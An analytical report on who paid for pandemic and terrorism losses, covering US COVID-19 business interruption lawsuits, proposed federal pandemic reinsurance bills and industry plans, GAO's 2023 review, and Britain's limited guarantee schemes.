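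Many firms based their claims on the closure orders. They argued that a restaurant that could not open its dining room had lost the use of its property, and that "loss" must mean something different from "damage" because otherwise the policy would not need both words. Insurers replied that "loss" meant total destruction or theft, while "damage" meant partial harm. They also said that losing the use of property is different from losing the property itself. The orders restricted what people could do but left the kitchens and tables unchanged.

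Other firms said the virus itself had been on their surfaces and in their air. In some older cases, courts had accepted that contamination could count as physical loss if it made a building unusable. In one New Hampshire case, the contaminant was the smell of cat urine. But most federal trial judges required a physical change that routine cleaning could not fix, according to Hauser (2021), *State courts not jumping on the federal bandwagon*, which drew on the University of Pennsylvania's project tracking the lawsuits.

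Insurers also pointed to the "period of restoration", the time for which a policy replaces lost income. It usually ends when the owner should have repaired or replaced the property, or when the business reopens somewhere else. If nothing needs repair, the period has no clear end, which suggests that the policy was meant for buildings that need repair. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court relied on this clause in 2024 when it rejected a dental practice's claim.

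Many policies also cover closures ordered by a "civil authority", but only when the authority is responding to damage at another property nearby. This cover typically starts after 72 hours and lasts three or four weeks, according to *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021) by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research group, so even a firm that met the damage condition would have recovered little of its losses from a long closure.

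### The virus exclusion of 2006

After the SARS outbreak of 2003, American insurers paid millions of dollars in business interruption claims, according to Campbell (2025), in *Companion Case Briefs*. In 2006 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced an exclusion for losses caused by viruses and bacteria. Courts generally enforced it, but they were more divided over exclusions that listed bacteria alongside fungus, rot and pollutants without mentioning viruses.

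About 17% of policies still had no virus exclusion in 2020. Their holders could argue that if the physical-loss condition already ruled out virus claims, insurers would not have needed the new exclusion, so the Insurance Services Office must have thought such claims might otherwise succeed. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since a careful drafter may exclude something that the policy probably does not cover anyway.

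Firms could also have bought explicit cover before the pandemic. In 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re, the broker Marsh and the disease-modelling company Metabiota began to offer insurance that covered business interruption from epidemics without physical damage, but GAO reports that they sold one policy.

### How the claims and lawsuits ended

By November 2020, American firms had made about 210,000 business interruption claims related to the pandemic. Insurers had paid about 3,600 of them, for a total of $420 million, and had closed 84% of all the claims without payment. Fewer than 3% of policyholders had claimed, so insurers had paid roughly one policyholder in 2,000. These figures leave out later settlements, but the lawsuits that followed did little to change how rarely insurers paid.

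The Pennsylvania tracker had recorded 2,389 cases by October 2023, though it may have missed some in state courts. Hotels, restaurants and other food businesses brought 37% of the business interruption cases. About 65% of the business interruption cases were in federal court. In early 2021, insurers were winning 90% of federal court rulings on whether to dismiss a case at the outset, but only 51% of those in state courts. By October 2023, every federal appeals court that had ruled on business interruption had sided with the insurer in its latest ruling on the subject.

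The agreement among federal judges means less than the number of rulings suggests. State law governs insurance contracts, and most state supreme courts had not yet ruled, so federal judges had to predict what those courts would say, and they often followed one another. Hauser describes a Texas ruling that took its analysis directly from earlier COVID-19 decisions, while a Pennsylvania state judge wrote 60 pages in favour of a gym the same day. In 2023 a federal appeals court asked Oregon's Supreme Court what Oregon law required. The state court declined to answer, so the federal judges made their own prediction and ruled for the insurer, according to Clausen Miller's *Reviewing Courts Continue to Rule for Insurers On Covid Coverage Claims*.

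State appeals courts did not side with many policyholders either. In late 2023 GAO found only three states where an appeals court had most recently favoured a policyholder in at least one case: Vermont, Pennsylvania and California. The supreme courts of Pennsylvania and California then adopted narrower readings in 2024. In Texas, an appeals court overturned a Houston jury's $12 million award to Baylor College of Medicine. Farella Braun + Martel's *Judges Wipe Out Business Interruption Policyholders’ First (And Only) COVID Win* calls the jury verdict the only policyholder victory in 1,199 trial-court rulings. That cannot be quite right, because a judge in Durham, North Carolina, had ruled for a group of bars and restaurants in October 2020.

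The Durham case was the most important exception. An intermediate court reversed the judge's decision, but the state's Supreme Court restored it on 13 December 2024. The justices thought both sides had a reasonable reading of "direct physical loss". Under a long-standing rule of insurance law, courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, because the insurer chose the words.

Two features of the policies helped the restaurants. Unlike most policies, theirs had no virus exclusion, and an owner said he had asked his broker for virus cover after a norovirus outbreak. The period of restoration could also end after twelve months, so it did not depend on a repair.

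On the same day, the court decided a second case, brought by Cato, a clothing retailer with more than 1,300 stores. The court accepted that Cato had described a physical loss, but the claim failed because Cato's policy excluded contamination, which it defined to include viruses. Coverage in North Carolina therefore depended on whether the policy excluded viruses. This seems a fairer test than the physical-loss condition, since a small firm can more easily find the word "virus" in a list of exclusions than guess how judges will interpret "loss".

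After the ruling, Campbell counted only Vermont and North Carolina on the policyholders' side, twelve states on the insurers' side, and seven where courts had sent cases back without deciding the point. The North Carolina decision came too late for most firms. Robinson Cole's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025), from a law firm that advises insurers, points out that policies in the state generally give customers two or three years to sue. A few firms have sued anyway. In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed a Durham pizza restaurant's claim for lack of detail but allowed the restaurant to amend it.

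Golden Corral, a national restaurant chain, lost its own North Carolina case in federal court in 2021 and later asked the federal appeals court to reopen it because of the 2024 decision. The judges refused on 15 July 2026, holding that only extraordinary circumstances could outweigh the finality of a judgment (Rabb 2026, *Despite 2024 Ruling, Appeals Court Won't Budge in Golden Corral COVID Case*). Restaurants that closed under the same state's orders therefore got opposite results, partly because of which court heard their cases and when.

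Insurers have since made the question less likely to arise again by adding or tightening virus exclusions and physical-damage conditions. They also withdrew most disease cover for cancelled events or raised its price. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, had received $270 million in insurance when it cancelled its 2020 championships. In 2022 it set up its own captive insurer.

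### Whether insurers could have paid

Insurers warned that paying for pandemic losses would ruin them. Their trade association estimated that closures were costing small firms between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. American home, car and business insurers had a combined surplus of about $800 billion, and commercial property policies brought in only $6 billion a month in premiums.

But most small firms had no business interruption insurance, and most of those that did had a virus exclusion. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation adjusts the estimate for the 30% to 40% of small firms with business interruption cover. The last row below also applies GAO's figure for virus exclusions:

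| Losses that insurers would pay | Per month | Three months | Share of $800bn surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All small firms | $255bn–$431bn | $765bn–$1,293bn | 96%–162% |
| Firms with business interruption cover | $77bn–$172bn | $230bn–$517bn | 29%–65% |
| Those without a virus exclusion | $13bn–$29bn | $39bn–$88bn | 5%–11% |

These figures are rough because they assume that insured and uninsured firms lost equal amounts, and they ignore policy limits. The trade association's estimate was also a worst case from the start of the pandemic, when losses were probably highest. Campbell uses similar adjustments to argue that the true cost would have been "in the millions per month", but the arithmetic gives billions.

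Even so, the last row suggests that the industry as a whole could have survived if every American court had ruled as North Carolina's did. The danger was greater for individual companies, because insurers do not share their surplus and those that had left out the exclusion would have borne the whole cost. If insurers had been made to pay despite the exclusions, the claims could have used up much of the capital that also backed the country's home and car insurance.

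### Bills to impose the cover afterwards

In 2020 and 2021, legislators in 16 states and Puerto Rico proposed bills to make insurers pay anyway, but none passed. Some of the bills would have cancelled virus exclusions in existing policies, and others would have removed the physical-loss condition or declared that the pandemic already met it.

The main legal objection was based on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which limits a state's power to change existing private contracts. The Supreme Court allows some exceptions, so courts might have upheld some of the bills, but no judge had to decide. The economic objection was that insurers had collected no premium for the excluded losses and might not survive paying them. Insurers lobbied against the bills using their estimate of monthly losses, which was misleading for policies without an exclusion but more relevant to bills that would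 have cancelled exclusions across a whole state.

Members of Congress also introduced two bills, one to override exclusions in existing policies and the other to reimburse insurers that chose to pay excluded claims. The second avoided the constitutional problem by having taxpayers cover the cost. Trade associations, including those of the insurers, preferred a federal fund that would compensate businesses directly, modelled loosely on the one for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress enacted none of these proposals.

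States had more success with workers' compensation. Twenty states presumed that nurses, police officers or other essential workers with COVID-19 had caught it on the job, so they did not have to prove where they were infected. In 2020 and 2021, insurers paid more than $1.1 billion on over 117,000 COVID-19 claims, including claims in states without a presumption, and the total was small enough for them to absorb.

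### What taxpayers paid

By October 2021, property and casualty insurers around the world had paid about $35 billion for losses from the pandemic, less than 1% of its total economic cost. Firms bore their remaining losses themselves unless a government helped them.

The US government provided about $1.2 trillion to small businesses, more than the roughly $1 trillion of capital that all American property and casualty insurers held at the end of 2022. The Paycheck Protection Program supplied the largest part, $792 billion between April 2020 and June 2021. Banks lent the money, and the government repaid the loans for firms that spent it mainly on wages. A second programme provided $405 billion, mostly in loans that firms had to repay themselves, so part of the $1.2 trillion only postponed their losses. The Paycheck Protection Program alone cost about 40 times as much as federal flood or crop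 insurance did in its worst year.

The programme reached firms much faster than insurance would have, since business interruption claims often take months or years to settle. It was quick partly because it did not measure what each firm had lost. A first loan was normally two and a half times a firm's monthly payroll. Two firms that each paid $40,000 a month in wages could receive $100,000 each, even if one had closed completely and the other had lost no customers.

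That made it an expensive way to save jobs. In *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022), the economist David Autor and nine colleagues estimated that the program preserved 2 million to 3 million job-years (one job for one year), at $169,000 to $258,000 each. Only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to business owners and others with a stake in the firms, including creditors and suppliers. About three-quarters of the total ended up with the richest fifth of households.

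Cost per job is a harsh measure of the programme because it also replaced business income, as insurance would have done. Money that went to the owner of a closed restaurant was not necessarily wasted, but an insurer would have required proof of the loss and paid nothing to a firm without one. Autor and his colleagues attribute the poor targeting to a lack of administrative systems to identify the firms in trouble.

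Britain could use its payroll tax system to direct furlough payments to particular employees. The scheme supported 11.7 million jobs at one time or another and cost about £70 billion, roughly 40 times the £1.7 billion in business interruption payments that the FCA recorded. So even where policyholders won in court, taxpayers paid far more than insurers did.

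## Pandemic pools that were proposed, and the guarantees Britain gave

In May 2020, while the US government was still lending to firms that had closed, legislators and insurers began to propose schemes to pay for the next pandemic. Several copied features of the terrorism programme. Insurers disagreed about whether private companies should carry any of the risk. According to GAO, none had come into effect by December 2023.

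### The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act

Carolyn Maloney, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, introduced the first bill, the *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020), on 26 May 2020. It would have let each insurer choose every year whether to join. Participating insurers would have had to offer pandemic cover in all their business interruption policies, including those for event cancellation, but customers could have refused it. The government would have paid only if the Secretary of Health and Human Services certified the outbreak as a public health emergency and participating insurers lost more than $250 million from it.

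The bill divided losses the way the terrorism Act does, but left insurers with a smaller share. Each insurer would have had a deductible of 5% of its previous year's premiums from most kinds of commercial insurance, and the government would have paid 95% of its losses above that, compared with 20% and 80% for terrorism. Insured losses above $750 billion in a calendar year would have gone unpaid. Eversheds Sutherland's *Pandemic Risk Reinsurance Program introduced in Congress*, a law firm's summary, points out that the Treasury could not have recovered its payments through surcharges on later policies. Taxpayers would therefore have borne the whole federal share.

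The bill clearly addressed only one of the two obstacles that American firms had met in court. It cancelled virus exclusions in the existing policies of insurers that joined, although an insurer could restore an exclusion if the customer agreed in writing. It did not mention the requirement for physical damage, which is a condition of cover rather than an exclusion. Insurers had to offer pandemic cover on much the same terms as their other cover, and those terms normally included that requirement. A court might have decided that Congress meant to override it, but insurers could have argued again that a claim required physical damage.

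Maloney's second version removed that doubt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2021* (2021) would have required insurers to offer new parametric cover with every commercial property policy, whatever the physical state of the building. Parametric cover pays a sum fixed in advance when a specified event happens, without anyone measuring the loss. A firm would have received part of its payroll and fixed costs for 180 days if the government certified an emergency and a state or local order closed its type of business.

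The new bill would have required insurers to join and to cover pandemic losses in their other commercial policies too, including general liability insurance and the policies that protect company directors from lawsuits. In return, the government would have paid 95% of every claim. IA Magazine's *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act Reintroduced in House* noted that the bill had no deductible, no later surcharge and no $750 billion cap.

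The federal reinsurance would have been free until the end of the fifth year after the bill became law. If Congress had passed the bill in 2022, insurers would have started to pay in 2028, four years before the programme expired. A nationwide pandemic certified in 2027 would have extended the free period to the end of 2032, after the programme had ended, so the government might never have charged for the reinsurance.

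The second bill got no further than the first. ProPublica's tracking page, *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2021*, lists 12 cosponsors, all Democrats, and no major action after the day Maloney introduced the bill.

### The insurers' plan, with no insurance in it

In May 2020, three trade associations, two for insurers and one for insurance agents, proposed an alternative called the Business Continuity Protection Program. APCIA's *Insurance Trades Unveil Federal Pandemic Solution* quotes Charles Chamness, the head of one of the associations, as saying "Pandemics simply are not insurable risks". The federal government would have carried the whole risk, while insurers and agents would have sold the protection and helped to run the programme.

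A firm could have bought protection for up to 80% of its payroll, benefits and operating expenses for three months. It would have had to buy at least 90 days before the emergency to receive anything. Once a state had ordered businesses to close, its governor would ask the President to declare a "viral emergency" on that basis. If the President agreed, the government would make payments on the first, thirtieth and sixtieth days to firms of the types that had closed. It could check afterwards that they had spent the money on staff and running costs.

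The associations described the plan as revenue replacement, and *Pandemic Response Revenue Replacement Mechanisms*, a comparison of five proposals on the US Treasury's website, says it was not an insurance product. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the plan would have charged every firm the same percentage of the costs it wanted to protect, regardless of location, industry or risk, according to Claims Journal's *Insurers Support Federal Backstop for Future Pandemics* (2020). A nightclub and a software company with equal payrolls would have paid the same, although the nightclub was far more likely to close. If low-risk firms like the software company therefore stayed out, the government would have been left with the customers most likely to claim.

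The plan did have one advantage over the Paycheck Protection Program of 2020, which had no advance records of the firms it helped. Firms would have submitted up to two years of tax returns when they applied, so the government would have known each firm's industry and normal spending before any emergency began.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation estimated the government's maximum cost for a three-month closure at between $612 billion and about $1 trillion, assuming every small business joined. The associations later added optional extra cover for large firms, with insurers carrying 10% of the risk and the government 90%.

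### Chubb's two-part plan

Chubb, one of the largest American commercial insurers, thought insurers could carry a small part of the risk if their losses had a firm limit. In July 2020 it proposed one scheme for businesses with up to 500 employees and another for larger ones. Both would have paid only if federal health authorities declared a pandemic, the federal government declared an emergency, and state orders closed or restricted businesses.

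Every insurer that sold business policies would have had to offer the small-business cover. It would have been parametric, paying up to three months' payroll after a 14-day waiting period if the firm did not lay off staff. In the first year, insurers would have paid 6% of the first $250 billion of claims, or $15 billion. Their share would have doubled over 20 years. The government would have paid the rest of that layer and all of the next $500 billion, without charging a premium for its share.

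Chubb's proposal for larger firms was a federal reinsurer called Pandemic Re. Joining would have been voluntary for insurers and customers, and the government would have charged for its share of the risk. Insurers would have settled claims in the ordinary way, up to $50 million for each firm. They would have paid 5% of claims until their payments reached $15 billion in total, and the government would have paid the rest, up to an overall limit of $400 billion.

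Chubb's *Pandemic Business Interruption Program* (2020) predicted that about 90% of small firms would buy the cover, but only 30% of larger ones. The difference came from a "strong opt out" in the term sheet. Small firms would have had the cover unless they declined it, and any that declined would have had to acknowledge that they would be ineligible for federal pandemic aid.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation doubted that a government would keep to this when firms that had declined began to fail. The doubt seems justified. A restaurant owner who expected Congress to give in would have had little reason to pay a premium, and the more owners who thought so, the harder it would have been for Congress to refuse them aid. Chubb's 90% depended on a threat that Congress might have abandoned within the first month of a pandemic.

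The main designs differed as follows in their first year:

| Design | Must insurers join? | Who pays the first dollar of a claim | Who pays the last | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 bill | No | Insurers | Government 95%, insurers 5%, up to $750bn | Certified emergency and $250m of insured losses |
| 2021 bill, parametric cover | Yes | Government 95%, insurers 5% | The same, with no cap | Certified emergency and closure order |
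| Insurers' plan, basic cover | No | Government | Government, with no cap | Governor's request, President's declaration and closure order |
| Chubb, small firms | Yes | Government 94%, insurers 6% | Government, up to $750bn | Declared pandemic, emergency and closure order |
| Chubb, large firms | No | Government 95%, insurers 5% | Government, up to $400bn | The same |

Two other plans were similar to these. A coalition of policyholders wanted insurers to keep 5% or 10% of the risk. Zurich, another large insurer, would have let insurers choose for each policy whether to keep 10%, 5% or nothing. Since an insurer could have passed all the risk on every policy to the government, Zurich's plan might have ended up much like the trade associations' plan.

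### One loss under two of the designs

Suppose that a pandemic causes $400 billion of insured losses to small businesses in one year, that every insurer has joined the program proposed in the 2020 bill, and that the losses fall on insurers in proportion to their premiums. *Pandemic Response Revenue Replacement Mechanisms* puts their combined deductibles at about $10 billion, which insurers pay first. The government then pays 95% of the remaining $390 billion, or $370.5 billion. Insurers pay the other $19.5 billion, bringing their total to about $29.5 billion.

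In the first year of Chubb's plan, insurers pay 6% of the first $250 billion, or $15 billion. The government pays the other $235 billion and all of the remaining $150 billion, for a total of $385 billion.

The same method gives these results for smaller and larger losses:

| Insured losses | 2020 bill: insurers | 2020 bill: government | Chubb: insurers | Chubb: government | Unpaid under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
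| $20bn | $10.5bn | $9.5bn | $1.2bn | $18.8bn | $0 |
| $400bn | $29.5bn | $370.5bn | $15bn | $385bn | $0 |
| $1,000bn | $47bn | $703bn | $15bn | $735bn | $250bn |

The 2020 bill would have made insurers pay more than half the cost of a limited outbreak. In a large pandemic, taxpayers would provide more than nine-tenths of the money paid out under either design, so the choice between them hardly matters to taxpayers. It matters much more to insurers, because Chubb's plan would limit their payments to $15 billion, while their 5% share under the 2020 bill would keep growing until losses reached the cap.

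Payouts to firms would also have differed between the proposals. Suppose a restaurant with a monthly payroll of $40,000 and other running costs of $20,000 a month closed for three months. The trade associations' plan would have paid up to $144,000, which is 80% of its costs for those months. Chubb's would have paid up to $120,000. Under the 2020 bill, the amount would have depended on the restaurant's insurance policy. By comparison, the restaurant's first loan from the Paycheck Protection Program would have been $100,000, with no premium.

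### Why insurers wanted a terrorism scheme but not this one

Many of the companies that lobby for the terrorism Act belong to the associations that opposed Maloney's bill. The simplest explanation for the difference is the size of the losses. InsuranceNewsNet's *Property Casualty Trade Group Updates Business Interruption Analysis* puts premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance at $4.5 billion a month. The industry's estimate of small firms' losses from one month of closures equals about five to eight years of those premiums.

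But a government backstop exists to deal with the size of a loss, and the 2020 bill capped what insurers would pay at about $47 billion a year. That cap was lower than the roughly $56 billion maximum that the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation estimated for terrorism, and within the $12 billion to $60 billion that some people GAO interviewed thought the industry could bear.

The difference is that insurers are more likely to reach the maximum in a pandemic. For terrorism, they would have to suffer $100 billion of losses in a year, spread so evenly that nearly every company exceeded its deductible. An attack on one city would not cause such losses, but a pandemic easily could, because it would close businesses insured by every company at once.

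David Sampson, who led one of the trade associations, said in *Insurers Group To Promote Pandemic Backstop Alternative to Congress* that a risk is uninsurable by definition when "the same thing happens everywhere at the same time". Chubb accepted much of this argument. In *The Essential Components of a Successful Pandemic Business Interruption Program* (2020), it noted that a pandemic, unlike a hurricane, is not confined to one place, period or kind of risk, and concluded that private insurers could not cover it without substantial federal help.

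A pandemic's lack of a geographical limit also makes it harder to repay a public scheme through surcharges, the usual method. The US Treasury can collect surcharges after a terrorist attack from firms across the country, most of which will have lost nothing, but after a pandemic it would have to collect them from businesses that had just reopened.

Insurers' other main objection concerned government decisions. Insurance normally covers accidents, and some of the analyses GAO reviewed concluded that a lockdown does not qualify because a government chooses to impose it. An insurer can study how a disease spreads, but its losses would also depend on how long each governor kept restaurants closed. Under most of the plans, a state's closure order would have triggered payments funded mainly by the federal government, so governors might have ordered closures more readily or kept them in place longer.

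That could have been an advantage. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation suggests that prompt payments might encourage early action against a disease and so shorten the economic damage. A business owner who knows the money will come has less reason to resist an order to close. It is uncertain whether insurance would lead to better-timed closures or just more of them, and no country had tried it on this scale.

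The 2020 bill had further drawbacks for insurers. Its deductible applied to each calendar year, so a pandemic that lasted from October to March could have required two deductibles. Insurers also had too few staff to assess millions of claims at once. And the government would have reduced its payment by the amount of any other federal aid for the same loss. For example, if an insurer had met its deductible and owed a restaurant $100,000, the government would normally have paid $95,000 of it. If the restaurant had received a $60,000 federal grant for that loss, the government would have paid only $35,000, and the insurer would have had to pay $65,000 instead of $5,000 unless its policy let it deduct the grant.

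The danger this would have posed to insurers is debatable. The industry's own estimates imply that a three-month closure would have caused insured losses of roughly $230 billion to $517 billion if every firm with business interruption insurance had held pandemic cover. Under the bill, insurers would have paid $21 billion to $35 billion of that, about a third to a half of the $66.2 billion profit that American property and casualty insurers made in 2019. The industry could have survived, though some companies might not have. GAO describes a study by Robert Klein and Harold Weston, who applied a similar formula to the 100 largest commercial insurers and found that many would have suffered severe losses relative to their capital.

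The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation also warned that if few insurers joined, each would have to carry more of the risk. Under the bill, each company's payment depended on its own policies, so each would carry more only if customers moved to the insurers that had joined. That was a real danger, because an insurer that joined when its competitors did not would have attracted the restaurants and theatres most likely to claim.

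Each group's position also suited its business. The trade associations proposed a plan that let their members earn fees without risking capital. The associations of brokers and corporate insurance buyers that endorsed Maloney's bill would not have had to pay the claims. Chubb's willingness to carry some of the risk, which Marsh and Farmers supported, is therefore better evidence that insurers could take part, although Chubb asked for a low, fixed limit.

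### What GAO found in 2023

GAO examined the proposals more than two years after the first vaccines arrived, when Congress no longer treated the issue as urgent. It interviewed insurers, brokers and business groups, and spoke with 17 experts. It also reviewed studies by actuaries, the OECD and the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body. These groups generally agreed that private companies could not insure most pandemic losses to businesses.

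The first problem was price. Two reinsurers told GAO that the difficulty of modelling pandemics could be overcome, but that businesses still could not afford a premium based on the true risk.

Zurich's proposal suggested an annual price, including a federal subsidy, of 2% of the maximum payment for firms with fewer than 500 employees. For the restaurant above, $144,000 of cover would have cost $2,880 a year. That would equal the expected annual loss if a pandemic triggered full payment once every 50 years on average. But a private insurer would also need about $141,000 of capital for each such restaurant, because all of them would claim at the same time. If investors wanted a 5% return on that capital, the price would rise to about $9,900.

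A government does not need to hold this capital in advance because it can borrow when the loss occurs. Public cover has this advantage even if the government is no better than private insurers at predicting pandemics. But if pandemics turned out to be more frequent than once in 50 years, taxpayers would cover the shortfall.

GAO considered three ways to make cover affordable:

- The government could charge the full price and help firms to pay it. The cost would appear in the budget every year, but officials would have to decide which firms qualified for help.
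- It could simply charge too little, as the federal flood programme did for years. Congress might not notice the cost until a pandemic arrived.
- It could charge nothing in advance and recover the money afterwards. Some firms might then decline the cover to avoid the later charge, unless everyone with commercial property insurance had to pay it.

Even cheap cover might not have found enough buyers. Most American businesses had no business interruption insurance, so they would have had to start buying a product they had never wanted. People tend to underestimate rare disasters, and after the relief of 2020 many owners would expect the government to help them again. A restaurant industry representative told GAO that many restaurants would not spend scarce cash on pandemic cover even at a fairly low price.

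An insurance broker was more optimistic and pointed to terrorism insurance, which about 60% of the market, measured by premium, had at the time. But GAO attributes that figure partly to the low price of terrorism cover and to mortgage lenders who insist on it, and pandemic cover would have been much more expensive.

One remedy is to make public aid clearly worse than insurance. After floods, federal disaster grants average about $5,000 per household, while federal flood insurance claims average about $69,000. A homeowner who relies on the grant therefore takes a large risk. The Paycheck Protection Program instead gave many small firms roughly what an insurance policy might have paid. GAO also considered making insurance compulsory, but expected businesses to resist and enforcement to be costly.

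Support among insurers had shrunk by this time. Two of the associations behind the Business Continuity Protection Program told GAO in 2022 and 2023 that they preferred direct aid or loans to any kind of insurance. GAO also interviewed three insurers and two reinsurers, and none of them wanted a scheme in which the government carried all the risk. Two of the insurers and both reinsurers were interested in sharing the risk with the government, but they expected the private share to be small. With so few interviews, these answers are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view was.

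GAO concluded that it was unclear whether federal insurance would be better than improved relief programmes. In 2021, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation had suggested combining the two, with a small automatic scheme to pay firms at the start and a larger package that Congress could design once it understood the disease. Munich Re proposed loans that businesses would arrange with the government in advance and could draw on if a pandemic began.

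### How to define the event

Most of these plans relied on parametric cover for small firms because nobody could assess millions of individual losses quickly. Who gets paid under such cover depends on how the trigger is defined. If the trigger is a local closure order, two similar restaurants on either side of a county line may lose the same income, but only one may be paid. A restaurant that stays open but loses its customers may get nothing.

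The World Bank had already found it hard to write a good trigger for payment. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014–16 in West Africa, it sold bonds that would release money to poor countries during an epidemic. For some viruses, the bonds could not pay until 12 weeks into an outbreak. Ebola returned, and in July 2019 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, but the outbreak never met the conditions for payment. The bonds paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until 27 April 2020, when much of the world had already locked down. The World Bank did not renew them.

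Lloyd's, the London insurance market, raised a harder version of this problem when it proposed Black Swan Re, a reinsurer for systemic events that nobody had named in advance. There is no obvious agency to declare such an event, as a health agency can for a pandemic, because the cause might be a failure of the electricity grid, a solar storm or something nobody has thought of.

Such a scheme could pay once total insured losses passed a set amount. But it would pay nothing for losses that ordinary policies excluded, and insurers tend to exclude a new cause as soon as it has cost them money. The scheme would work only if the policies underneath it also covered unnamed causes, which would mean deliberately restoring the silent cover that regulators and insurers have been trying to remove.

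Alternatively, a minister could decide whether an event qualified. This would be flexible, but policyholders would not know in advance which events their policies covered. American firms faced some of that uncertainty after the Boston Marathon bombing.

A third approach would measure the damage to the economy regardless of its cause, for example by a sudden fall in business income across the country. It would be hard to distinguish a catastrophe from an ordinary recession this way. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation raised this problem even for pandemics, where insurers might end up paying for a general fall in demand as well as for closures. Without a named cause, a reinsurer could end up covering every deep recession, a far larger commitment than any of the pandemic plans.

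### The guarantees Britain gave

Some European governments gave narrower guarantees during the pandemic. In April 2020, Belgium guaranteed €50 billion of new short-term bank loans to firms but made the banks share the losses. According to GAO, the banks bore losses up to 3% of the amount lent and split the next 2% equally with the government, which covered 80% of anything higher. If a tenth of the €50 billion went unpaid, the banks and the government would each lose €2.5 billion. Sweden limited the state's share to 70% in a smaller programme. Sharing the losses gave banks a reason to refuse firms that were unlikely to recover, which they would not have had if the government had taken all the risk.

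Britain gave three guarantees, for trade credit insurance, film and television productions, and live events. Trade credit insurance pays a supplier if a customer fails to settle its bills. Without it, a supplier may demand cash in advance just when its customers have none, so a recession can spread from one firm to the next when insurers withdraw cover.

The government announced the film and television scheme in July 2020. Studios could legally reopen after the first lockdown, but insurers would not cover the risk that an infection would stop filming. GAO reports that productions found it almost impossible to raise money without that cover. The scheme charged a fee and compensated productions for delays caused by the pandemic, up to 20% of their budget. If the government agreed that a production had to be abandoned, it would pay up to 70%. Backers would still lose at least 30% of the budget,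 so they had good reason to continue filming.

The Live Events Reinsurance Scheme followed in September 2021. The government shared the risk with insurers so that organisers could buy cover against cancellation due to COVID-19. It limited the scheme to £800 million, roughly a thousandth of the $750 billion cap in Maloney's first bill.

These schemes were much easier to introduce because they were small, but they also had a different purpose. The American plans would have paid businesses for income they lost while they were closed. The film and live events schemes helped businesses start work again when a lack of insurance was keeping them shut. If a production went ahead without interruption, the crew had jobs and the guarantee cost the government nothing.

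The British schemes also covered a known disease, so nobody had to define a future pandemic or estimate how often one would occur. Low take-up mattered less too, because other public programmes were already supporting wages. GAO similarly says that small American schemes could be useful as part of a wider response even if few firms joined.

Because Britain waited until the danger was known, its schemes came too late to help organisers with the cancellations of spring 2020. The film scheme came four months after the first lockdown, and the live events scheme 18 months after it. Organisers had to bear that spring's losses themselves unless they already had insurance or received other aid.

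## Who bore the losses, and whether the state should have

The table compares who paid for each catastrophe with who would pay if another of the same kind happened now.

| | Firms | Insurers | Reinsurers | Later premium payers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terrorism in Britain:** the bomb of 1992 | Uninsured losses | Part of the claims | Part of the claims | No surcharge | No scheme yet |
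| The next attack | Everything, if they declined cover | First £0.45bn | Pool Re and its private backers, up to £10.7bn | Repay the Treasury's loan | Return past fees, then lend without limit |
| **Terrorism in America:** the attacks of 2001 | Uninsured losses | About a third of the claims | About two-thirds of the claims | No surcharge | A fund for victims |
| The next attack | Everything, if they declined cover, and losses above the $100bn cap | A deductible, then 20% | Part of the insurers' share | Repay federal money after a moderate attack | Much of the federal share after an extreme one |
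| **COVID-19 in England** | Most lost income | At least £1.7bn | Part of the insurers' bill | No surcharge | About £70bn for furlough across the UK |
| The next pandemic | Most lost income | Claims on policies that still cover new diseases | Part of those claims | No surcharge | Whatever relief ministers choose |
| **COVID-19 in America** | Most lost income | $420m by November 2020 | Little | No surcharge | About $1.2tn, partly in loans |
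| The next pandemic | Nearly all lost income | Very little | Very little | No surcharge | Whatever relief Congress chooses |

For terrorism, laws and contracts fix most of the taxpayer's share in advance. For a pandemic, politicians decide it after the losses have begun.

Reinsurers' large share of the 2001 loss helps explain why the market then failed. The economists Jaffee and Russell (2007), in *Terrorism Insurance*, report that no American primary insurer lost more than $1 billion, while Lloyd's, Munich Re and Swiss Re together lost about $8 billion. Later customers also bore some of the cost, even without a surcharge. Commercial property insurance became much more expensive after the attacks, according to Cummins (2005), in *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?*

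### A pattern and its exceptions

These cases suggest a pattern. The losses from a catastrophe that nobody had listed fall first on insurers that wrote broad policies, or on firms without cover. Insurers then exclude that kind of catastrophe. If the government creates a backstop, the backstop covers only the peril that has just occurred.

Insurers paid claims from the September 11 attacks under policies that mostly did not mention terrorism. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had approved terrorism exclusions, according to Cummins. Congress then created a federal reinsurance program that covered only terrorism.

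The first part of the pattern is nearly always true, because a firm bears any loss that its insurer does not. The pattern also fits the English COVID-19 claims poorly. Those insurers had written narrow clauses about local outbreaks, not broad policies, and they paid because the courts applied those clauses to a national outbreak.

Insurers sometimes exclude a risk before it causes a catastrophe. American insurers excluded losses from viruses in 2006, after SARS had cost them only millions of dollars. The 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center had a higher insured cost, which Jaffee and Russell put at $800 million in 2005 dollars, yet insurers neither priced nor excluded terrorism afterward. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* calls this omission surprising.

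Exclusions do not always remove cover. State law, for example, required workers' compensation insurance to keep covering terrorism. Cummins gives a 27% take-up rate for terrorism cover in 2002, but later Treasury reports give that figure for 2003. If 2002 is right, more than a quarter of commercial policyholders had terrorism cover in a year when the federal scheme existed for only five weeks.

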